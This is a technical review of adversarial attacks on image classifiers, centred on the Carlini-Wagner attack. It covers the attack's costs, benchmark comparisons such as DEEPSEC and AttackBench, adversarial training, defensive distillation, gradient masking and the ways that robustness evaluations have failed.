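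A shorter CW attack used a single value of $c$ and at most 100 steps, with $c$ and the step size tuned for each dataset. In untargeted attacks, it succeeded at least 99% of the time, but its distortion was higher than that of the full attack by 14% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 110% on ImageNet. Against the hardest target class, it succeeded on only 31.7% of MNIST images and 66.2% of ImageNet images, while the full attack always succeeded.

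These runs cut both the number of steps and the search over $c$, so they don't isolate the value of the steps after the first success. They do confirm that a short run can make a classifier seem to resist the CW attack, especially a targeted one, which may have to change the image more and need a larger $c$.

### What the attacks cost

Carlini and Wagner published rough ratios instead of exact running times because only some of their programs processed many images at once. Attacking hundreds of images in parallel made their $L_2$ program 10 to 100 times faster, but they hadn't parallelised the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ programs. Their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, except for BIM, where the factor was 10. Their $L_0$ attack was 2 to 10 times slower than the optimised JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which they considered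 fast enough for a real attacker.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly reports that the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks took about two minutes per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that rate, attacking 1,000 images one after another takes about 33 hours with one target class per image and about 12 days with all nine.

On one graphics card, Rony's runs of the $L_2$ attack took 14 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images, 30 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 35 hours for ImageNet, or about two minutes per ImageNet image. He gives no times for DeepFool because the Foolbox version ran on an ordinary processor, one image at a time, but the two attacks can be compared by their number of gradient computations. DeepFool used an average of 98 on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. The CW attack needed between 500 and 1,400 times as many, a much larger ratio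 than Carlini and Wagner estimated for running time.

### DEEPSEC and its disputed numbers

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform built to compare many attacks and defences under uniform conditions. They rewrote the attacks to fit a common interface and reported success rates at set budgets, which the original CW experiments lack. On an undefended MNIST network with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, FGS succeeded 30.4% of the time, BIM 75.6% and PGD 82.4%. JSMA, limited by its own parameter to changing about a tenth of the image, succeeded 76% of the time.

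These figures are too low. Carlini (2019) demonstrated this for two of the attacks in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*. His own FGS program reached 66% on DEEPSEC's network, more than double the published rate, and the CleverHans version of JSMA reached 95%. For BIM and PGD, he relied on earlier work by Mądry and colleagues, who reported 100% at the same budget. Carlini helped invent the CW attack, so he has an interest in how competing attacks perform, but his corrections make them look stronger.

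Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGS program 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published gap between BIM and PGD is also 6.8 points. If those attacks vary as much as FGS from run to run, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Ling and colleagues published no error bars.

Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation limits were also too large to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. Its $L_\infty$ limits went as high as 0.6, although a limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey. DEEPSEC also scored every attack in every norm, although each attack was designed to minimise only one. An $L_2$ attack such as the CW attack could therefore look inefficient in $L_\infty$, for the same reason as in the results of Chen and colleagues.

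## Later benchmarks and adversarially trained classifiers

Many of the problems Carlini found in DEEPSEC came from reimplemented attacks and badly chosen limits. Cinà and colleagues built *AttackBench* five years later to avoid both. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taking each attack from the popular libraries that offer it and, when possible, from its inventors' code. They scored each implementation on the distances it found.

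### One allowance for every attack

Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. An attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. They enforce this limit with a counter around the network instead of changing the attack's code. Once the attack has used all its queries for an image, the counter returns zero gradients, so the program can keep running but can't improve its result.

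The counter also keeps the closest adversarial image found during the run, regardless of what the program returns. A program that continues after its first success can therefore improve its result but not worsen it.

The benchmark runs each fixed-budget attack ten times to search for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which it succeeds. It doubles $\epsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

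The CW attack needs a larger cut in steps because most implementations allow 10,000 for each value of $c$. Cinà and colleagues reduced the steps per value until the whole search over $c$ fit within the benchmark's limit. Their results therefore show how the attack performs with about 1,000 steps in total, whereas Carlini's own program may take 90,000.

To score an attack $a$ on one network, they take the smallest distance $d^*$ that any attack found for each image. The largest of these distances is $\varepsilon_0$. They define the score, called optimality, through areas under curves of accuracy against budget, but it can also be written in terms of distances:

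$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\sum_x \max(\varepsilon_0 - d_a(x),\, 0)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d^*(x)\big)}$$

The sums include only the images that the network labels correctly before any attack. Suppose the best distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1.2, 2 and 3.4. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 3$, and the score is $(1.8 + 1 + 0)/(2 + 1 + 0)$, or about 93%.

An attack can score highly even when it produces considerably more distortion than another. One very robust image can make $\varepsilon_0$ ten times the typical distance, in which case an attack that doubled all the typical distances would still score about 89%.

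### Where the CW programs rank

The table gives optimality in the $L_2$ norm, in percent, for untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. The first has no defence. The others are a network with a certified defence, an adversarially trained one that Cinà and colleagues chose for its robustness to attacks not seen in training (A), one that obscures its gradients, and one adversarially trained with data augmentation (B). AdvLib and ART are attack libraries.

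| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Trained A | Obscured gradients | Trained B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 |
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 |
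| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 |
| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| CW, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 |

The best CW program averages 81.8 over the five networks and ranks 15th of 42 $L_2$ implementations. DDN and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, share the lead at 92.9. No CW program ranks higher than ninth on any single network, but the best one is only about three points behind the leader on the undefended network and on network B.

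BIM, with its outer search over $\epsilon$, averaged 88.3. So with equal computation, it did better than every CW implementation in the norm for which Carlini and Wagner built their main attack.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On network A, the CleverHans version of CW scored 18 points higher than the Foolbox version and less than three points below DDN. Implementation differences explain some of the spread. According to Cinà and colleagues, some CW code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. On the undefended network, the ART version made 475 forward passes and 1,524 backward passes. The Torchattacks version, which keeps $c$ fixed, made about 200 of each on the same network and left most of its allowance unused.

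Scores for programs that often failed may be unreliable. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version of APGD has a reported success rate of 5.2% and an optimality of 66.2%. These figures almost certainly cannot both be right, because an attack that fools the network on so few images should have an optimality close to zero. The comparison is most reliable on the undefended network and network A, where all five CW programs succeeded on at least 99.4% of images.

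The $L_\infty$ version of CW did much worse. Its ART and AdvLib implementations both averaged about 63, the same as FGS with a search over $\epsilon$, while BIM averaged 94.6. In the original experiments, BIM and CW had performed almost equally well in this norm. The small query allowance probably explains part of the change, because CW has to run another minimisation each time it lowers the limit $\tau$. It can't explain the AdvLib result on network A, where the attack fooled the network on every image but scored only 0.6, using less than a third of its allowed queries.

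*AttackBench* has no results for the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. σ-zero leads in that norm, with an average score of 98.4 on CIFAR-10. VFGA, an $L_0$ attack that stops early, needed far fewer queries and scored 80.2, but on ImageNet it fooled the networks on only 63.6% of images.

### Four rivals that keep working at the boundary

Like CW, the attacks that overtook it continue after they first fool the classifier. They differ from CW mainly in how they keep the image near the decision boundary, and none of them needs a trade-off constant.

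The first is Rony's attack from the worked comparison, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which adjusts the permitted distance by 5% at each step. To choose a direction, it computes the gradient of the cross-entropy, scales it to the current step length and adds it to the change so far. It then stretches or shrinks the whole change to the permitted distance. Because of the scaling, the tiny gradients that a confident network produces around the original image don't lead to tiny steps. The step length falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, so the direction settles as the distance does.

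Rony derived the 5% from the way image files store brightness. The smallest possible change is one level in one colour value, a distance of 1/255. Since the attack rounds the image at each step, it must be able to reach a distance below 1.5/255. If the distance starts at 1 and shrinks by a fraction $\gamma$ at each of 100 steps, this requires $(1-\gamma)^{100} < 1.5/255$, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.05.

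On ImageNet, DDN took less than 10 minutes for 1,000 images and did better than Rony's 35-hour run of the full CW attack. That run took about six seconds per step for the whole set, so ten minutes allows roughly 100 steps. Cutting CW to 100 steps had more than doubled its distortion. Therefore, at equal numbers of gradient computations, DDN's changes were less than half the size of CW's.

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool, but it accounts for the allowed range of pixel values and biases each step towards the original image. After a success, it moves part of the way back to the original and restarts from there. On network A, DeepFool scores 27.1 and FAB scores 97.4. DeepFool stops at its first success, and it used just 91 of the roughly 1,000 steps available to it. This is only one of the differences between the two attacks,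 but FAB shows what a search of this kind can gain by using the remaining steps.

Both attacks performed very poorly on the network that obscures its gradients. FAB fooled it on 98.2% of images but scored only 1.2, so its adversarial images must have been far from the originals. A linear approximation is of little use when the gradient provides almost no information about the surrounding region. CW also follows gradients, but in small steps, and its best score on this network was 79.0.

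The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, and that may look nothing like the original, so its whole search takes place after the first success. It finds the decision boundary between the two images and then moves along it. At each step it treats the nearby boundary as flat and solves a small optimisation problem to find the boundary point closest to the original within a limited radius of the current point.

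Cinà and colleagues rank this attack next to last of the 42 $L_2$ implementations on CIFAR-10, with an average of 30.9, but the low score is due more to the starting procedure than to the walk. On the undefended network, Foolbox's implementation made 634 forward passes and no backward ones, so it never reached the step that uses gradients. It succeeded on 5.4% of images, barely more than the share the network already misclassified. On network A, where it did make backward passes, it succeeded on 81.6% of images and scored 78.5.

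The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends DDN's approach to the $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms. It follows the gradient within a permitted distance and records the smallest successful change so far. After each success it shrinks the permitted distance towards the size of that change, and after each failure it increases the distance. Its average $L_2$ score in the benchmark is 90.8, two points below DDN and nine above the best CW program.

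Nearly all the top-ranked attacks set the length of the step independently of the size of the gradient, as DDN does. Few of them use Adam, the optimiser in CW, and those in first place also reduce their step size during the run. Cinà and colleagues conclude that these features help an attack converge, though they compared complete attacks and did not add or remove one feature at a time.

### The 2026 benchmark

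By 2026, some researchers who combined attacks to get the smallest distances they could no longer included CW. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published that July by Scionis and colleagues, starts from a pool of seven minimum-distortion attacks that includes DDN, FMN and σ-zero but not CW, FAB or Brendel-Bethge.

One member of the pool is APGD converted into a minimum-distortion attack. The original searches for the highest loss within a fixed $\epsilon$. The new version instead adjusts $\epsilon$ for each image during the run, as FMN does, shrinking it towards the best distance after a success and expanding it otherwise. From time to time it also halves its step size and returns to the best adversarial image so far.

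Scionis and colleagues then use a greedy procedure to decide how many queries each attack should get. At each stage, it picks the improvement in optimality that requires the fewest queries. For $L_2$, it chose the converted APGD and two other attacks from the pool, Alma and PDGD, but left out DDN. DDN may still be strong on its own, because even a strong attack can add little to a combination that already finds the same images.

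Some attacks also received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, since running them longer rarely brought the image closer to the original. For some attacks, then, continuing after success soon brings little improvement, and the queries may be more useful in a different search.

With 12,000 queries per image, the combined attack lowered the measured $L_2$ accuracy of 13 networks by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack, the usual test at a fixed budget. In $L_\infty$, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more than the combined attack.

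The distances also allow comparisons that testing at a single budget doesn't, because the network that looks strongest at one budget may not be strongest at another. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at different $L_2$ budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

### What early stopping saves

Once an attack with a fixed perturbation budget succeeds, running it longer brings no benefit. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used this fact to shorten $L_\infty$ PGD. Their program stops attacking an image as soon as the label changes or the search returns to a point it has already visited.

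The second rule is safe because PGD has a fixed step size and does not use earlier gradients, so the next point depends only on the current one. If a point comes up twice, the steps between the two visits will repeat forever, and none of them fooled the network the first time. Most such loops form at the edge of the budget, where a step carries the image outside and the projection puts it back. The program detects loops by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each change to the image.

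Doldo and colleagues tested 12 defended networks, allowing up to 1,000 steps per image. Measured accuracy was the same with and without the check for loops. The check saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet networks and 42% on the fifth. The highest saving was 96%, on a CIFAR-10 network, but loops were very rare on two CIFAR-100 networks, where the check saved less than 2%.

These percentages don't include the gain from stopping on success, because the ordinary PGD in the comparison stopped on success too. One ImageNet network labelled 38,740 of the 50,000 test images correctly, so running PGD for 1,000 steps on each of those would take 38.7 million steps. The ordinary version took 29.1 million, and the one with loop detection took 2.7 million. Stopping on success therefore saved a quarter of the steps, and most of the remaining steps were on images that PGD never altered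 successfully.

The images that fooled this network took a median of three steps. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so after three steps no pixel had moved by more than three-quarters of it. Stopping early made the change smaller, although the method doesn't search for the smallest change.

Neither rule works for CW, which needs to keep taking steps after it first succeeds. Loop detection fails because Adam's running averages may send the attack in a different direction when it returns to the same point.

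Doldo and colleagues also report that their PGD often matched or beat APGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.0% against PGD and 69.4% against APGD. In *AttackBench*, APGD scored higher, with an average $L_\infty$ score of 97.5 for the original version and about 93 for AdvLib's PGD. Settings may explain the disagreement, since ART's version of APGD, which starts from five random points instead of one, averaged only 77.5.

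AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a loss based on logits, FAB, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients. Each later attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, which saves computation between attacks rather than within them.

AutoAttack uses far fewer queries on images it fools than on images that survive. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 195 queries per image on a network that AutoAttack fooled on every image, and 7,566 per image on one where 77.1% of images survived. The counts for the other networks lie close to a straight line between these two, and extending the line gives almost 9,800 queries for an image that survives all four attacks.

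The 195 queries are about the number that 100 steps of APGD would use at two queries per step. APGD thus seems to run all 100 steps on an image even if it fools the classifier at step 3, and AutoAttack drops the image only afterwards. The remaining 97 steps aren't meant to reduce the change to the image, because APGD raises the loss within the budget. FAB looks for small changes, but AutoAttack runs it only on the images that both versions of APGD failed on, and reports only whether each image survived the attacks.

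### Networks trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with altered ones. In the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, each training step has two parts. PGD first looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the network then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

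Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ for the permitted changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the training images.

Mądry and colleagues list "CW" among the attacks they used to test the resulting networks. They ran PGD inside the usual $L_\infty$ budget with the logit margin in place of cross-entropy, which is different from the CW attack of the earlier sections. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps of this attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. On MNIST, with 40 steps each, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2%, respectively. The margin loss gave a slightly weaker attack on both datasets, even with more steps on CIFAR-10.

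PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss has no distance term, no constant $c$ and no search for a smaller change. If $\kappa$ is 0, the gradient of the loss vanishes when the label changes, and the image stays where it is because no distance term pulls it back toward the original. The result measures how well the margin works as a loss for PGD, not how far away the closest adversarial image is. Readers who find a column headed "CW" in a table of robust accuracies therefore need to check whether it refers to this hybrid or to the original attack.

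AutoAttack's logit-based loss derives from the same margin. It divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged. Findings differ on how much the choice of loss matters. Cinà and colleagues found that on ImageNet the original APGD, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2 in $L_2$, while AdvLib's version with the newer loss scored 95.9, though the two programs may also differ in other ways. Doldo and colleagues saw only marginal differences between the two losses on CIFAR.

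Adversarial training also makes the real CW attack harder to set up. Rony found that adversarially trained MNIST networks often need a larger $c$. In the formula for linear classifiers, a more distant boundary and flatter logits both raise the threshold for $c$. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away and may also flatten the logits, which could explain the finding. A short run with a fixed $c$ can therefore fail more often on a defended network for reasons that have little to do with the defence.

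Rony trained networks on DDN images, which lie close to the boundary, instead of PGD's worst-case images. With $L_2$ changes limited to 1.5 on MNIST, his network kept 87.2% accuracy, against 67.3% for the one by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, his kept 67.6% and theirs 56.1%. The comparison probably favours his networks, because Mądry and colleagues trained theirs to resist $L_\infty$ changes and the test used $L_2$.

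Friendly adversarial training, proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in 2020, stops PGD early. They argued that worst-case images can be too hard for a network that has just begun training, because some lie deep among the images of another class. Their method runs PGD on each training image until the network misclassifies it, continues for at most a few more steps, and trains the network on the result. The number of extra steps starts at zero and grows during training, so the images become harder as the network improves. If the network never misclassifies an image, PGD runs for the full number of steps.

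On CIFAR-10, their network labelled about 89% of unaltered images correctly, against 87% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy against 20 steps of PGD was about 46% for both. Stopping early seemed to have recovered some accuracy on unaltered images without reducing robustness, and it made training faster.

Later in 2020, Pang and colleagues compared many of the small choices in adversarial training. They found that stopping PGD early during training raised accuracy on unaltered images and left accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack almost the same, but lowered accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger test. A network trained mostly on images just across the boundary may have learned to resist short attacks better than long ones, and a short PGD test can't reveal the difference.

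## Defences that were broken and evaluations that failed

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of an earlier attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded every time despite the defence. The earlier attacks had failed largely because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Researchers later found that several other defences had seemed effective because their tests were faulty. These researchers often chose defences whose tests they already doubted, so the cases show how tests can fail but not how often they do.

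### Training at temperature 100

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

The ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. At $T = 100$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give nearly equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330.

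The defender first trains a network, the teacher, at a high temperature. The teacher labels each training image with a probability for every class, so a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". A second network of the same shape trains on these soft labels at the same temperature. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 and classifies images with the second network.

Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes the network less sensitive to small changes. If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature reduces the slope of every probability with respect to every pixel. They expected the sensitivity to stay low when the temperature was set back to $T = 1$, though they called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

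They tested the defence with JSMA, limited to changing 112 values per image. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. It also shrank the gradients available to an attacker by factors of up to $10^{30}$. A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted FGS. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, FGS succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% against one distilled at $T = 100$.

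### How the gradient rounds to zero

The argument about sensitivity holds only for fixed logits, and training changes them. A network trained at $T = 100$ must still give the correct class a probability near 1, which requires logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) for each image and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer divided by 100.

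Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's in an ordinary network. The runner-up then has $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the correct class's probability. If distillation raises the difference to 200, the ratio becomes $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a probability of exactly 0 for the wrong classes and 1 for the correct one.

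An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class. The gradient of that loss depends on the difference between the stored probabilities and a perfect prediction, which is zero here. The gradient and its sign are therefore also zero, so FGS leaves the image unchanged. BIM takes many steps but doesn't change the image either, because it would compute the same zero gradient at each one.

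L-BFGS, which is targeted, should do better in exact arithmetic, because the logarithm in the cross-entropy undoes the flattening of the softmax. But a program that computes the target's probability before taking the logarithm rounds that probability to 0. L-BFGS can be repaired without changing the network. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked again when it minimised their logit margin, and they say that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax would also repair it.

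The JSMA variant used in the original tests worked from probabilities and failed for the same reason. The variant that uses logits also failed, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to its giving every logit equal importance. It may leave a pixel unchanged even though changing it would help the target class by 10, because the change would also help a class with no chance of being chosen by 15. They say that larger logits magnify this flaw, but that can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 100 would change neither the signs nor the ranking by which JSMA chooses pixels. Distillation must also have altered the logits relative to one another.

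Carlini and Wagner had already repaired JSMA in an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided the logits by $T$, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is unfair because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

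Rounding errors of this kind still affect attacks that use cross-entropy. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescale each image's logits so that the largest exceeds the second largest by a chosen amount $t$. With two classes, the gradient is then proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which is largest when $t$ is about 1.28 and practically zero when $t$ is 200. They report that their loss produced stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than ordinary cross-entropy or the CW margin.

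### The CW attack on distilled networks

The CW attack avoids the problem because its classification term uses logits directly. On networks distilled at $T = 100$, all three versions succeeded on every image. This table compares their mean distortions for random targets with those on undefended networks:

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
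|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the $L_2$ distortion rose by 25%, but it understates the increase on CIFAR-10, where the distortion rose by 82%. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still very small, since a distortion of 0.60 spread over an image comes to less than three levels of brightness per value.

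Some of the increase may come from the attack rather than the defence, because larger logits call for a smaller $c$, and a $c$ that is too large can increase the distortion. Two separately trained networks can also differ by chance.

To see whether temperature mattered, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original work, JSMA's success rate had fallen from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, and Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they ran JSMA themselves. But the mean distance that the CW attack found was almost uncorrelated with temperature (a correlation of $-0.05$). Raising the temperature had therefore disabled JSMA without moving the adversarial images farther away. They report this experiment only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10.

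Dividing the logits by $T$ should also restore the gradient for FGS, but FGS still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why. Papernot and McDaniel allowed FGS a change of 0.3 on MNIST, but its failure doesn't show that the networks were safe against changes of that size, because the CW attack needed only 0.18 on average for random targets and 0.25 for the hardest.

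In their short paper, Carlini and Wagner advise finding out why an attack fails. JSMA was never meant to be optimal, so a defence that stops it may do nothing against a slightly different attack. They also broke distillation by transferring adversarial images made on an undefended network.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if an attacker can't use them to find adversarial images, even though such images exist nearby. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) counts distillation as an example. It also reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instability.

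Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design inevitably masks gradients. They distinguished three causes of this masking and gave a way to overcome each.

Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, or one that is numerically unstable. Suppose a defence cleans an image with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. Cleaning changes the image only a little, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real $g$ when computing the output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

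$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Other defences alter the image or the network at random. A gradient from one run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker then looks for a change of variables that avoids differentiating through those rounds.

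Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the methods broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy within the distortion limit fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

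They ran each attack for as many steps as it needed to converge, between 100 and 10,000, and used the CW objective when the perturbation was limited in $L_2$. They think the choice of optimiser matters far less than whether the attack is iterative.

They also list signs that a test has met masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
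- An attack with no limit on distortion sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The last sign would have exposed the problem with FGS on distilled networks, because when the gradient is exactly zero, FGS leaves the image unchanged however large a perturbation is allowed.

### Returning the last image or the best one

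An attack can also find an adversarial image but fail to return it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that many attack programs return the image from the last step even if it doesn't fool the network and an earlier one did. They call this a silent success. The PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all had this fault.

The fault should do little harm on an ordinary network. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so an image that has crossed the boundary usually moves farther past it. Pintor and colleagues included an undefended network and an adversarially trained one as controls, and found no silent successes on either.

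They did find images that fooled the network during the attack but not at the end when they tested k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs those are, so the loss changes abruptly and a step meant to raise it may return the image to the correct class. In the original style of test, with 50 steps of PGD, the network kept 67% accuracy, but 23% of the images had fooled it at an earlier step and then stopped doing so. If that is 23% of all 100 test images, returning the best version of each image would have lowered the accuracy to 44% without any extra steps.

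Along with that repair, Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image and ran the attack for longer. Together, these changes reduced the accuracy to 9%. They don't report the effect of the repair alone.

Silent successes occurred on 33% of images for a defence that transforms its input at random, although the defence classified only 32% correctly after the attack. Both figures can be right because the same image may fool such a classifier on one query and not on the next. This also makes a single success during the attack weaker evidence than it would be against a network that always gives the same answer for the same image.

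In a fixed-budget attack, any image that fools the network within the limit is equally good. Pintor and colleagues choose the image with the lowest attacker's loss. In the $L_2$ version of the CW attack, the best image is the successful one closest to the original, and Carlini's program saves it. Stopping at the first success, as Doldo and colleagues do with PGD, also prevents the error, because the last image is then a successful one.

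AutoAttack has a related fault in that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one. This doesn't affect the result on the network under attack, but anyone who then tries the returned image on a second network is testing an unaltered image.

### Searches that stop too soon

Another of the defences combined several networks trained to differ from one another. Its original test used 10 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 0.03, so a search starting from the original image could not quite reach the edge of the budget. With 100 steps, measured accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

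To detect unfinished searches, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest attacker's loss $\hat{L}$ found up to each step. They then calculate how much of the whole improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

They set $k = 10$ and treat a search as incomplete if $D$ is at least 1%. The plateau stop in Carlini's $L_2$ program uses a similar comparison, but to end a search that has stopped improving.

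In a 10-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so $D$ equals 1 whenever the loss has improved at all. The indicator would therefore flag any such run, whether or not the attack succeeded. The fall from 48% to 0% is much better evidence that the ensemble's test was too short.

More steps are not always enough. Two defences try to detect adversarial images. One measures how much the network's decision changes around an image, and the other, deep neural rejection, adds a class for suspicious inputs. Both had passed tests with a version of PGD that multiplied the raw gradient by the step size instead of taking the gradient's sign, so the steps were tiny where the gradient was tiny. Pintor and colleagues repaired both tests by changing how the attack used the gradient or the loss and running more steps, so the effect of the extra steps alone is unknown.

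The table gives the accuracy of all seven defences under attack, in percent.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on nearby decisions | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
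| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Each result comes from only 100 images, so small differences mean little, but most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance. Carlini co-wrote this study and the earlier ones on distillation and masked gradients. His involvement matters less than it might elsewhere, because anyone can check an adversarial image by giving it to the network.

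Running both versions of APGD and keeping the lower accuracy would have exposed four of the seven defences, but it would still have overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all, the random transformations and JPEG compression. For JPEG, the original attack used DeepFool to make images on a network without the compression step, and most of those images no longer fooled the network after compression. The repaired attack approximated the gradient of the compression and used PGD to make the misclassification stronger.

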